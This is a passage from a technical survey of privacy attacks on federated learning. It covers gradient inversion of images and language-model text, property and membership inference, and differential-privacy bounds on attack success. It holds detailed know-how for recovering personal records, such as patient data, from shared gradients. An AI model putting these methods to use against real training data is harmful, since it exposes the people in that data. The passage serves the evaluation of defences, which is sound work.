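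Over the hospital's two local steps in the section on rounds, the average gradient was (−11.775, −2.71, −2.71). The starting model gives (−13, −3, −3) for the same patients, so an attack that computes gradients on that model won't match the observed average even with the correct records. A model about 28% of the way from the starting model to the final one gives almost exactly the right gradient. An existing attack searches for such an intermediate model along with the images.

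This works well here because the model is linear. In a neural network, the gradient can change nonlinearly with the parameters, so the average gradient over several models need not equal the gradient on any model along the straight line. Xia and colleagues let the point leave the line, with a penalty for moving far from it, and average the gradients on two models placed symmetrically around the point. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, their attack cut the typical pixel error by about 40% compared with the one-point attack.

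The adversary must know a lot to recover single records from a batch. Xia and colleagues give it the labels, the number of images, the batch size, the step size and the number of steps. Du and colleagues consider such training settings typically unavailable to the server, while others count them as part of the ordinary protocol. The server often sets them itself and so knows them.

*Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of local steps using microscope images of lung and colon tissue. The score is PSNR, which rises by 20 for every tenfold drop in typical pixel error. Each step uses 16 new images.

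| Local steps | Images behind the update | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 18.40 | 12% of the full range |
| 2 | 32 | 16.74 | 15% |
| 4 | 64 | 15.57 | 17% |
| 12 | 192 | 13.55 | 21% |

The table mixes two effects, because more steps also mean more images. When Fan and colleagues put 64 images into a single step, the PSNR was 16.06, only slightly higher than the 15.57 for four steps of 16. At this size, the number of images provided most of the protection, and hiding the intermediate steps added little.

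### Text from language models

Text is easier to check than images because a language model has a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. The gradient of its first layer is a mixture of the lists for the tokens in the batch, so the adversary can test every token in the vocabulary and discard those that do not fit the mixture. The rank depends on the number of tokens instead of the number of records. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each list has 768 numbers, and two film reviews of 400 tokens each exceed that limit. The gradient then has full rank, and every token in the vocabulary fits.

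Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, deal with this by scoring tokens instead of accepting or rejecting them. Their attack has three stages:

1. It uses separate parts of the gradient, one for each of the model's attention heads, to rank all tokens and keep a pool of likely ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from the pool, guided by the gradient and by a language model's sense of which words fit together.
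3. It computes each candidate's gradient, and picks a small set of candidates whose weighted sum best reproduces the observed gradient.

The adversary doesn't know the labels, so it gives every candidate the same stand-in label. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original word sequence an attack recovers, on a scale up to 100. On GPT-J-6B and film reviews of up to 512 tokens, the attack scored 89 for batches of four and 76 for batches of 16, while the previous best attack scored 58 and 32. Li and Li still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128.

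A language model supplies part of any such reconstruction, so common phrases are weak evidence of a leak compared with names. In one example, the attack recovered the name of a television character along with the actress who played her, a pairing that a language model is unlikely to produce by chance.

Li and Li also tested federated averaging with GPT-2 on short film reviews. The attack recovered 99% of words after two passes over the client's data and about 96% after 20. Repeated passes hide less than Fan and colleagues' extra steps because they reuse the same sentences instead of adding records. Smaller steps also helped the attack, which scored above 99% after ten passes with a step size of 0.00001 and about 95% with 0.0001. Small steps leave the model close to where it started, so the total change is almost a multiple of one exact gradient.

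### The dispute over practical risk

Whether reconstruction is a realistic threat matters in practice. Valadi and colleagues describe two Swedish healthcare providers that used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that gradient inversion could expose personal information from the shared models, and the project did not continue.

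Valadi and colleagues argue that the risk of reconstructing images from gradients is often exaggerated. They attacked five modern networks trained on full-size photographs (224 by 224 pixels), with one image per gradient, known labels and proxy statistics. Only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable image, and with two images per gradient it gave only noise. SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T revealed traces of overall colour, and MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 revealed almost nothing. Three object detectors also resisted the attack during normal training. Du and colleagues likewise conclude that reconstruction works only early in training and that simple changes to the gradient defeat it.

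Fan and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion. They reviewed published federated learning projects to find typical settings, and assumed the attacker didn't know the clients' data distribution or normalization statistics. Their attack infers the labels from the gradient and matches only the largest half of the candidate gradient's values. On CIFAR10 with batches of 16, it reached a PSNR of 23, compared with 10 for the gradient matching method of Geiping and colleagues. On the tissue images, it also beat two attacks that use generators trained on the clients' data distribution.

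| | Valadi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Li and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Everyday photographs | Tissue images, photographs | Sentences and film reviews |
| Main models | Recent image networks | A small convolutional network, ResNet10 | Language models |
| Records per gradient | 1 or 2 | 16 to 64 | 1 to 128 |
| Labels | Known | Inferred | One stand-in for all |
| Success means | Recognisable content in a chosen image | Low average pixel error, or recognisable to volunteers | Recovered words |

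The two image studies overlap least in the models they attacked. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions don't cover the small convolutional networks common in medical imaging, which are roughly what Fan and colleagues attacked. Both studies also tested vision transformers, but they measured success differently. Fan and colleagues report a PSNR of 15.6 for batches of 32 tissue images, which is a typical pixel error of 17%. A single flat colour could match that score if the image's pixels vary by 17% around their average, so a PSNR at this level could come from images that Valadi and colleagues would count as failures.

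The human judgements in Fan and colleagues' study are more informative. After 12 local steps, three volunteers found a strong overlap in content between the original and the reconstruction for 20% of images, compared with 0.35% for a competing attack. At that rate, about 39 images would be recognisable in an update covering 192 patients' images, although an adversary who wants every image would still fail.

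The studies also disagree about why attacks fail. Valadi and colleagues think the gradients of modern networks don't contain the image in a form that matching can extract. Fan and colleagues blame the search, arguing that a gradient almost certainly has only one solution because it has far more values than the data, for example 97 parameters per unknown pixel value in a batch of 64 small images. This count overstates the evidence, since many of the values can be calculated from the others. The weight gradient of a layer with 512 units and 3,072 inputs has about 1.6 million values, but for a batch of 16 its low rank means only 57,088 of them can vary independently. Even a unique solution may be impossible to find if very different images produce almost the same gradient.

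Valadi and colleagues use a strengthened version of the kind of matching that failed in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Their negative results are good evidence that this attack fails, but weaker evidence that a better one would. Running Fan and colleagues' attack on Valadi and colleagues' networks, with the same images and judges, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the attack.

Neither study covers the Swedish project, which used tables of patient data. The first layer of such a model usually receives the records themselves, so an adversary can work with the patients' values directly, as in the example with three units. But tables have few columns. With 30 columns and a batch of 200 patients, the rank can't exceed 30, and the mixtures include every possible record. The adversary then can't use the first layer's gradient to learn the batch size or narrow down what the patients'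 records could be.

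## Telling missing knowledge from a poor attack

Researchers dispute whether image reconstruction fails because gradients lack the information or because the search doesn't find it. Comparisons of threat models raise the same question. If an adversary with 100 shadow records scores lower than one with 1,000, the 100 records may contain too little information, or the adversary's classifier may work poorly with small samples.

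### Why extra information never hurts an optimal adversary

An optimal adversary makes the best possible guess from everything it knows. Learning more can't lower its success rate, because it can ignore the extra information and guess as before.

The same result follows from the probabilities. Let g be the observed gradient and h something extra, such as a gradient from another round. Without h, the adversary names the most probable answer and is right with probability

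max over a of P(a | g)

With h, it is right with probability

average over h of [max over a of P(a | g, h)]

P(a | g) is the average of P(a | g, h) over the possible values of h, and the average of the maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Suppose one gradient makes "women" 60% likely, and a second will either raise this to 90% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. With one gradient, the adversary answers "women" and is right 60% of the time. With both, it switches to "men" when the probability of "women" falls to 30%, and is right 80% of the time.

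The rule also applies when the better-informed adversary could simulate what the other one sees. An adversary with a clean gradient can add noise to it, so an optimal adversary does at least as well on clean gradients as on noisy ones. If the secret belongs to one record, an adversary with the gradient of a batch of 16 can mix in a shadow record's gradient to simulate a batch of 17, so larger batches can't help an optimal adversary. If the whole batch shares the secret, the adversary can't do this because it doesn't know which kind of record to add, so the rule allows attacks to improve as batches grow.

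When comparing attacks with different knowledge, the adversary's probabilities must be right, since an adversary with a wrong prior can do worse with a gradient than without one. The comparison must also use the success rate, AUROC or TPR at a fixed FPR, and not the advantage, because the advantage can fall when the adversary becomes stronger. For example, if an adversary learns some of a record's fields, its success rate might rise from 70% to 75% while the success rate of the baseline guess rises from 50% to 70%, which lowers the advantage from 0.40 to 0.17.

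### Checking a results table

In a table of results, every adversary should score at least as high as any adversary that knows strictly less. These invented AUROCs show how to check this.

| Shadow records | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Two results fall where they should rise. If each number is a mean over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of a difference between two means is about 0.013. The fall from 0.86 to 0.85 in the first column is smaller than that and could be chance. The fall from 0.92 to 0.88 in the first row is about three standard errors, so the ten-round attack is probably wasting information, since an adversary with ten rounds could at least match 0.92 by discarding five of them.

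This table has 27 pairs in which one adversary knows strictly more than the other, so attack success will sometimes be two standard errors lower for the better-informed adversary by chance, and three standard errors is a safer threshold. A table can also pass the check when every attack in it is poor, because poor attacks often improve smoothly with more data.

An attack may also be poor if it does not improve when the adversary knows more. Li and colleagues' adversary with 100 shadow records, for example, did no better with ten rounds than with five. Nakarmi and colleagues' attack did better with the model's last layer than with the whole model. Since the whole model includes that layer, the attack on the whole model was not optimal.

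Comparing a larger attack with a smaller one can change a paper's conclusion. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tests a method for transmitting images while hiding a sensitive attribute. The researchers attacked every system again with a larger classifier, ten times as much training and four learning rates. On face photographs, the leakage score rose from 0.564 to 0.572 for the unprotected system and fell from 0.552 to 0.535 for the protected one. They attribute the fall partly to overfitting, because the attack chose its learning rate by its accuracy on its own training data. Anyone who can run the larger attack can also run the smaller one, so the protected system's score should stay at 0.552. That reduces the gap between the systems from the reported 0.037 to 0.020.

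### Two attacks on the same noisy gradients

The clearest case of a poor attack making a defence look strong is Li and colleagues' property inference on noisy census gradients, described in the section on prior knowledge. The adversary shortened the gradients in one of two ways. Its usual method, max-pooling, keeps the largest of several consecutive values. The alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which the gradients vary most and records each gradient's position along the top 50.

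| Per-step ε | Shortening method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.9 | Max-pooling | 0.30 | 0.2% | 57% |
| 96.9 | PCA | 0.98 | 73% | 94% |
| 6.46 | PCA | 0.70 | 5% | 70% |

The first two rows have the same threat model and the same noise, so the whole difference comes from the attack. Someone who set the noise level by testing the max-pooling attack would have added far too little. Reducing the PCA attack's AUROC to 0.70 took 15 times as much noise.

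PCA probably works better because it combines many values. Suppose women's and men's gradients differ in each of 3,000 values by 0.05 standard deviations of the noise. One value gives an AUROC of 0.51. Adding all 3,000 with the right signs gives a separation of 0.05 × √3,000 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.97. A principal component is a weighted sum of this kind. Max-pooling keeps single noisy values, and the trees in a random forest split on one value at a time.

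The PCA rows also show that the weaker noise, at ε = 96.9, contributed little to the variation in the scores. In the model with two normal curves, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a separation of about 3.0, and an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.75. Fifteen times the noise therefore reduced the separation only fourfold. If noise had caused most of the variation at ε = 96.9, the separation would have fallen by close to fifteenfold.

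### Why an AUROC far below 0.5 is a warning

With 5,000 runs divided evenly between two answers, an attack that guesses at random gets an AUROC within about 0.016 of 0.5 in 95% of experiments. The max-pooling attack's AUROC of 0.30 is a mean over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.077, so it is almost six standard errors below 0.5. The attack therefore separated women from men to some extent, but ranked them the wrong way round. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.70, the same as the PCA attack achieved against 15 times the noise.

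An optimal adversary never scores below 0.5, because any adversary that did could reverse its answers. Li and colleagues don't explain their result. A score below 0.5 can come from a classifier trained on gradients unlike those in the test, a programming error that swaps the labels, or cross-validation. For example, if a researcher holds out one woman from a balanced sample, men become the majority of the rest, and a classifier that has learned only which group is larger will predict that she is a man.

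The advantage formula hides this warning because it replaces negative values with zero. The max-pooling attack's advantage was 0.0001, which looks like a perfect defence, although the attack did worse than always guessing the larger group. A report should therefore also include the raw success rate and the AUROC.

### When the adversary knows the defence

A static adversary trains its classifier on ordinary shadow gradients, while an adaptive one first applies the client's defence to those gradients. Li and colleagues tested both with property inference on the census data. Three defences cut the static adversary's advantage to zero. The first was pruning, which sets all but the largest 1% of the gradient's values to zero. The second sent only the sign of each value, and the third was adversarial perturbation, a small change meant to fool a classifier.

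The adaptive adversary got around all three defences. Its advantage was 0.94 without a defence, 0.78 against pruning and 1.00 against adversarial perturbation.

The static adversary's results of zero mostly show that a classifier fails on inputs unlike its training data. A gradient in which 99% of the values are zero is easy to recognise, so an adversary could detect the pruning without being told about it.

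Pruning a gradient or keeping only its signs greatly reduces its size but preserves much of its information about the secret. A pruned gradient still shows which values were largest. To see how much the signs preserve, suppose a value varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and its average differs by a small amount δ between women and men. The probability of a plus sign then differs by 0.40δ. A sign that is plus about half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the separation is 0.80δ instead of δ. If an attack combined many such values and had a separation of 3 on the full gradient, it would still have 2.4 on the signs, and its AUROC would fall only from 0.98 to 0.95.

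Adversarial perturbation adds information about the secret. The client trains its own classifier to guess the secret from gradients, then shifts each value by up to 0.005 in the direction that makes this classifier wrong. Suppose one value averages 0.001 for women and −0.001 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the averages are 1 standard deviation apart. The defence shifts women's values down by 0.005 and men's up by 0.005, which moves the averages to −0.004 and 0.004, now 4 standard deviations apart. An adaptive adversary then ranks almost every pair of a woman and a man correctly, while a static one ranks almost every pair backwards.

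Anyone with a raw gradient can prune it, but computing the perturbation requires knowing the secret. This is why the adaptive adversary could do better against the perturbation than against undefended gradients without breaking the rule about extra information.

Li and colleagues conclude that a successful defence must reduce the mutual information between the secret and the released gradient. If the secret has two equally likely answers and the gradient carries only 0.1 bits about it, no adversary can be right more than 68% of the time. But a researcher who estimates this information by training a classifier will underestimate it if the classifier is poor.

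An adversary that knows the defence can also fail because its attack is poor. In the same comparison, differential privacy at ε = 96.9 was the only defence that held the adaptive adversary's advantage near zero when the adversary used max-pooling. When it used PCA instead, its advantage was 0.82.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Research on reconstruction attacks went through the same cycle. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) concluded that clients could defend against the best existing attacks with little loss of accuracy. A year later, Wu and colleagues' learned attack beat the older attacks on defended gradients because it was trained on shadow gradients protected by the same defences.

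An attack that searches for an image whose gradient matches the client's can also adapt to a defence. In *SVDefense*, Luo, Yau and Song (2025) apply the client's pruning to the attack's own trial gradients. They conclude that a defence should change every part of the gradient irreversibly. They also criticise randomly changing the client's learning rate as a defence, because it alters the gradient's length but not its direction, and many attacks compare only directions.

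The same objection may apply to clipping. *MineGrad* (2026) presents an attack that recovers text from the gradients of language models. The attack still worked when clients pruned 99% of the values but failed when they clipped gradients to 1, so the paper suggests that clipping could be a better defence. If clipping means shortening the whole gradient, it removes little information. Patient A's gradient from the start of the report, (−6, −2, −2), becomes (−0.90, −0.30, −0.30), and division still gives her age, three decades, and her sex, female. Only the length of stay is lost, because it depends on the size of the error. With this kind of clipping, the attack may have failed even though most of the information was still in the gradient. Clipping each value separately would remove more.

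Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-tested five defences against membership inference on finished image classifiers. They found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leak about tenfold by averaging over all records and using weak or unadapted attacks. Earlier work had also compared the defences with badly tuned differential privacy, which made them look better without changing the measured leak.

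One of the defences, HAMP, randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the order of its predictions. The standard attack, which relies on those scores, found 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model correctly labelled 18 slightly altered copies of an image, and found almost three times as many members.

Averages can hide the exposure of individual records. For example, the "name and shame" defence reveals whether one particular record was in the training data and nothing about any other. In a data set of 50,000 records, this raises the average true positive rate (TPR) by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence passes any evaluation that averages over all records. Exposure is also uneven in real models. On an ordinary classifier, a membership inference attack had a TPR of 4% over all images and 99.9% for the most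 exposed image, both at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Aerni and colleagues therefore measured the attacks on canaries, which are records chosen to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real records, such as mislabelled images. A defence that trains the final model only on synthetic images had seemed one of the most private, but the attack found 72% of the canaries. All the defences leaked at least 5.5 times as much as differentially private training of similar accuracy, even though that training used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

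More recent evaluations still find large gaps between weak and strong attacks. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines membership inference on tokenizers, which split text into pieces for language models. Removing revealing tokens lowered the AUROC of a naive attack to 0.548, but an attack that looked for traces of the removal reached 0.694.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that use a trained face classifier to reconstruct the faces of people it can identify. They changed only the attack's loss function and its learning rate, which they raised tenfold. The table gives the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised as the right person.

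| Defence | Standard attack | Best of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 0.969 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.459 |
| NegLS | 0.105 | 0.692 |

NegLS, which weakens the signal that the attack follows, seemed the most private of these defences under the standard attack, but it leaked more than TL-DMI under the best version. The undefended model also leaked more under the best version than under the standard one, so re-tuning the attack only for the defended models would have made the defences look worse than they are.

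Scoring, like the attack, can understate how much the gradients leak. For a model trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, one classifier recognised 43% of the rebuilt faces and another recognised 90% of the same images.

### Checks on the attack

Before attributing a low score to missing knowledge, a researcher can run these checks:

1. Try several kinds of classifier under each threat model. The random forest won Li and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison used undefended gradients of single records, and the best classifier there need not be the best for noisy gradients of whole batches.
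2. Spend the same tuning effort on each threat model. Every adversary should get the same number of settings to try and choose among them using its own held-out shadow batches. The researcher should then score the winner on fresh runs. If five equally good attacks each have a standard error of 1.6 points, the best score among them will be about 1.9 points too high on average.
3. Run a positive control, a case in which the attack ought to succeed. Valadi and colleagues did this before reporting that modern networks resist reconstruction. They showed that their attack, strengthened with exact normalization statistics, worked on an older network. For an inference attack, a researcher can divide batches at random into two groups and add a small fixed vector to the gradients of one group, sized so that the best possible attack would have a separation of 1. An attack that then gets an AUROC of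 0.60 instead of 0.76 is using only about a third of the available separation.
4. Run a negative control by shuffling the secrets, so that they no longer match the gradients. The AUROC should return to about 0.5. A higher value means that the experiment itself leaks the answers, for example because the same records appear in training and test batches.
5. Check the numerical precision. When Valadi and colleagues attacked an object detector called YOLOv8-nano, the quantity the attack minimises changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. Ordinary single-precision numbers close to 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding can hide the whole change. The attack produced a uniform image in single precision and faint but visible structure in double precision.
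6. For reconstruction, test whether the search has anything to follow. Valadi and colleagues move in small steps from noise to the true image, and at each point compare the step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. For three object detectors in normal training, a random step beat the step towards the image 88% to 97% of the time, so the search had no reliable direction. The test can't confirm that an attack will work. For one image classifier, random steps won only 9% of the time and the attack still failed. On full-size photographs, random steps never won for any network, including those that resisted the attack.

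## What guarantees against strong adversaries imply for weaker ones

Experiments give lower bounds on leakage, because a successful attack proves that the gradients leak at least as much as it recovered. An attack's failure never proves that gradients are safe, however carefully a researcher checks the attack. Upper bounds come from proofs, which cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

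Differential privacy puts both kinds of bound on one scale. If training satisfies it with parameters ε and δ, any attack that tests whether a particular record was in the data has

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If an attack finds 60% of members at a false positive rate of 1% and δ is tiny, ε must be at least log(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1. If a proof gives ε = 8 for the same system, the true value lies between about 4.1 and 8.

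The gap between the guarantee and what attacks achieve is often far wider. Swanberg and colleagues note that the best reconstruction attacks have failed against models trained with ε between 100 and one billion, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Either the attacks were poor, or their adversaries knew less than the adversary in the proof.

### The adversary who knows every record but one

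The definition of differential privacy compares two data sets that differ in one record, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows all the other records, which is unrealistic for almost anyone. The standard analysis of private training also assumes that the adversary sees the noisy gradient from every round. This is realistic for a federated learning server, but it overstates what someone who only downloads the finished model sees.

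Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this implicit adversary into one that researchers can simulate. Their informed adversary has every training record except the target, the trained model's parameters, and the training algorithm and its settings. It may also have side knowledge about the target. They call this adversary unrealistic but study it because a defence that holds against it also holds against weaker ones.

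For simple models, the informed adversary can calculate the missing record. Suppose the hospital trains its length-of-stay model until the loss can fall no further. The gradients of all its patients then add up to zero, so the missing patient's gradient is the negative of the sum of the others. The adversary computes this gradient and, unless the model's error for that patient is zero, recovers the patient's age and sex by division, as in the first worked example.

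To attack neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a second network to turn a model's parameters into the one training image the adversary lacked. The second network reconstructed recognisable digits and photographs from classifiers with up to 100,000 parameters. The images were much better when the adversary knew the model's starting parameters, as a federated learning server does. The adversary did not need to know how training had divided the records into batches.

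Three steps show that a guarantee against the informed adversary carries over to a weaker one. Let w be all the records other than the target's, and let a and a′ be two possible values of the target's secret.

1. For any fixed w, differential privacy gives P(g | a, w) ≤ e^ε × P(g | a′, w), where g is what the adversary sees.
2. An adversary who does not know w averages both sides over the possible values of w, weighted by how likely each one is.
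3. Every term in the first average is at most e^ε times the matching term in the second, so the same is true of the averages.

The third step needs the same weights on both sides, so the adversary's beliefs about the other records must not depend on the target's secret. If a patient has an inherited condition, for example, her relatives probably have it too. An adversary that doesn't know the relatives' records can learn about them from the gradient, and this can change its belief about her condition by more than the factor e^ε. The informed adversary already knows the relatives' records, so that information is part of its prior. Swanberg and colleagues therefore require the target records to be independent of one another.

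### From a prior to a limit on success

Differential privacy caps the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule at e^ε. If p is the probability that a guess is right before the adversary sees the gradient, the odds afterwards are at most e^ε × p/(1 − p). Converting these odds back to a probability gives the bound that Swanberg and colleagues prove:

success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

At ε = 1, the odds that an adversary's guess is correct can grow by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72. A guess with a prior probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to at most 0.73, and one with a prior of 0.01 to at most 0.027. Under the same guarantee, an adversary with the stronger prior can become fairly confident, while one with the weaker prior still has little reason to believe its guess.

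The success criterion can be loose, such as guessing someone's age to within five years. Then p is the chance that a person drawn from the population would fit the guess.

The bound also shows how much privacy different secrets need. If an adversary's best prior guess has probability p, its advantage is at most p(e^ε − 1) / (1 + p(e^ε − 1)). Swanberg and colleagues calculated the ε that keeps this advantage at or below 0.05 for three kinds of secret. The priors in the second column follow from their results.

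| Secret | Prior probability of the likeliest value | ε that keeps the advantage at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | One in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in an email, given the surrounding text | About 0.5% | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | About 18% | 0.25 |

People choose passwords such as 123456789 so often that protecting the most common one takes a far smaller ε than protecting a random number. Tests with random secrets can therefore make a large ε look safe for data that people did not choose at random.

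The formula assumes that ε limits the effect of replacing one record with another. If a guarantee instead limits the effect of adding or removing a record, ε doubles in the formula, because a replacement is one removal and one addition. For an even prior and ε = 1, this raises the bound from 0.73 to 0.88. Guarantees for Gaussian noise also include a small allowance δ, which adds a correction to the bound.

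Swanberg and colleagues tested the bound on census-style data. Using noisy counts with ε = 1, an attack guessed the sex of 65 out of 100 people correctly, compared with 56 from the prior alone. With a prior of 56%, the bound allows about 78% accuracy, or up to 84 correct guesses out of 100 at 95% confidence. The attack may have been poor, or the noisy counts may leak less than the guarantee permits.

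A second experiment separated these explanations. Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on planted secrets, then compared the bound with the success of a practical attack and of the best possible attack on an idealised version of the same noise. When all values of the secret were equally likely, the best attack nearly reached the bound. When some values were more likely than others, the bound was higher than any attack could reach. At ε = 10, the practical attack fell well short of the best one, probably because it had access only to the final model.

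### Three ways to bound the same guess

Balle and colleagues proved an earlier bound, which they call reconstruction robustness. If the best guess made without the model's output succeeds with probability κ, no adversary succeeds with probability above κe^ε. This bound is simpler than the one from Swanberg and colleagues, but looser. It can exceed 1, which makes it uninformative, and it always uses the most likely record, whatever the adversary guessed.

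The second weakness matters when some secrets are much more likely than others. Suppose 18% of people use the most common password and one in a million uses a certain rare one. At ε = 1, reconstruction robustness limits the adversary's chance of success to 0.18 × 2.72, or 49%, even if the adversary guesses the rare password. The newer bound limits the chance that this guess is right to about 2.7 in a million. But for noise that needs the allowance δ, computing the newer bound from the adversary's actual guesses requires many simulated runs, and the simpler version of the bound also uses the probability of the most likely value.

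Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, bound attack success using a mechanism's whole curve of trade-offs between false positives and missed members, which a single ε describes poorly. They prove that an attack with a baseline success rate of p succeeds at most as often as the best membership attack finds members at a false positive rate (FPR) of p. With Gaussian noise that gives a separation of d = 1, the best membership attack finds 9% of members at a 1% FPR, so an informed adversary with a 1% baseline chance of guessing a record succeeds at most 9% of the time.

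This table compares the bounds when the only known fact is that replacing a record changes probabilities by at most e^ε.

| ε | Success without the output | Swanberg and colleagues | Balle and colleagues | Kulynych and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | No limit | 82% |
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 60% | No limit | 99% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The three bounds agree when the secret is hard to guess and ε is moderate, but differ when the secret is easy to guess or ε is large. The table puts the method of Kulynych and colleagues at a disadvantage because it works best with the full curve, but Swanberg and colleagues also found their own bound tighter when they compared the two on Gaussian noise.

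A tighter bound lets a designer add less noise for the same limit on risk. Kulynych and colleagues cut the noise by about 20% when fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of text, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 70%. For the state-level release of the 2020 US census (ε = 10.6), older methods bounded the gain in an adversary's success rate at 99 or 73 percentage points, while the method from Kulynych and colleagues bounded it at 52.

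They also calculate that the gain is almost zero for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, because always guessing "no disease" is already right 99.99% of the time and no adversary could gain more than 0.01 points. If the census noise behaves like Gaussian noise, though, a 52-point limit corresponds to d = 1.4, and an informed adversary could still find 18% of the people with the disease at a 1% FPR. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing a convenient baseline.

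Two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can differ in how well they protect against reconstruction. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (Biswas, Dras and colleagues, 2025) compared Gaussian noise with noise that changes only a gradient's direction. At matched privacy parameters, Gaussian noise gave more accurate models, but directional noise resisted reconstruction better.

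### An adversary who knows only the population

The bounds so far account for a weaker adversary's poor prior, but they still assume that it might know all the other records. Not knowing them also weakens its attack, because they then act as noise.

In the model of scores from the section on batch size, a client adds up the scores of 65 records and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The target's score is 4 standard deviations above average. An informed adversary subtracts the 64 scores it knows, so only the noise obscures the target's score. This gives d = 4/2 = 2, and the adversary can detect the target with 84% accuracy. For an adversary who knows only the population, the other 64 scores also act as noise, so d = 4/√(64 + 4), or about 0.49, and accuracy falls to 60%.

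Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, define practical membership privacy, a guarantee against this weaker adversary. The adversary knows a list of 2n people but not which random half is in the data, and tries to tell whether a particular person is. The guarantee, with parameter ε̃, limits the likelihood ratio to e^ε̃, so the adversary is right at most 1/(1 + e^−ε̃) of the time. Any mechanism with ε-differential privacy satisfies this guarantee with ε̃ no larger than ε, and ε̃ can be much smaller.

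The paper's main example is the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random and favours those that suit the data. For some populations, ε̃ is only ε/75. With ε = 7.5, the worst-case limit on the adversary's accuracy exceeds 99.9%, but ε̃ is 0.1, so an adversary who knows only the population is right at most 52.5% of the time.

Lowy and colleagues measured the two causes of the reduction separately. In one simulation with ordinary, evenly spread data, ε was 28.5 over all possible data sets. It fell to 5 for data sets drawn from that population, because the population contained no extreme records. The adversary's uncertainty about who was in the data lowered it further, to 2.14. Protection was still weak at that value, since an adversary can be right 89% of the time. When two of the 12 people were extreme outliers, uncertainty accounted for nearly all of the reduction, lowering ε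 from 10 to about 0.12.

The notion has several limits:

- It depends on the population. Lowy and colleagues calculated ε̃ for particular lists of people, and another list could give a much higher value.
- The simulations with the exponential mechanism used data sets of six people, because the calculation takes exponentially longer as the data set grows. They expect larger data sets to give smaller values.
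- Their simulations with Gaussian noise used 100 people and δ = 0.01. A mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record in full also satisfies differential privacy with that δ, so it is a generous allowance.
- The guarantees do not add up over several releases, because each release can reduce the adversary's uncertainty about the other records.

The last limit matters most for shared gradients. An adversary who sees fifty rounds learns about the whole data set as training proceeds, so a value of 0.1 per round does not imply a total of 5. Lowy and colleagues present their notion as a way to interpret ε and do not recommend it as a replacement.

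### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality is a different kind of upper bound, which starts from the mutual information between the secret and the gradient. Suppose the secret has m possible answers, H is the adversary's uncertainty about it in bits, and I is the mutual information. An adversary with error probability t must satisfy

H − I ≤ H₂(t) + t × log₂(m − 1)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains after the adversary sees the gradient, and the right side is an upper bound on it. Learning whether its guess is right would take the adversary at most H₂(t) bits, where H₂(t) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability t. The guess is wrong with probability t, and the adversary would then also have to learn which of the other m − 1 answers is correct.

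Li and colleagues use a common shortcut that replaces H₂(t) with its maximum of 1 bit, which gives

t ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

Their distribution inference attack has six equally likely answers, so H = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) instead keeps H₂(t) and solves for t numerically. The table compares the highest success rates that the two methods allow.

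| Information about the secret | Shortcut | Numerical solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 32% | 17% |
| 0.1 bits | 36% | 32% |
| 0.5 bits | 53% | 53% |
| 1.5 bits | 96% | 82% |

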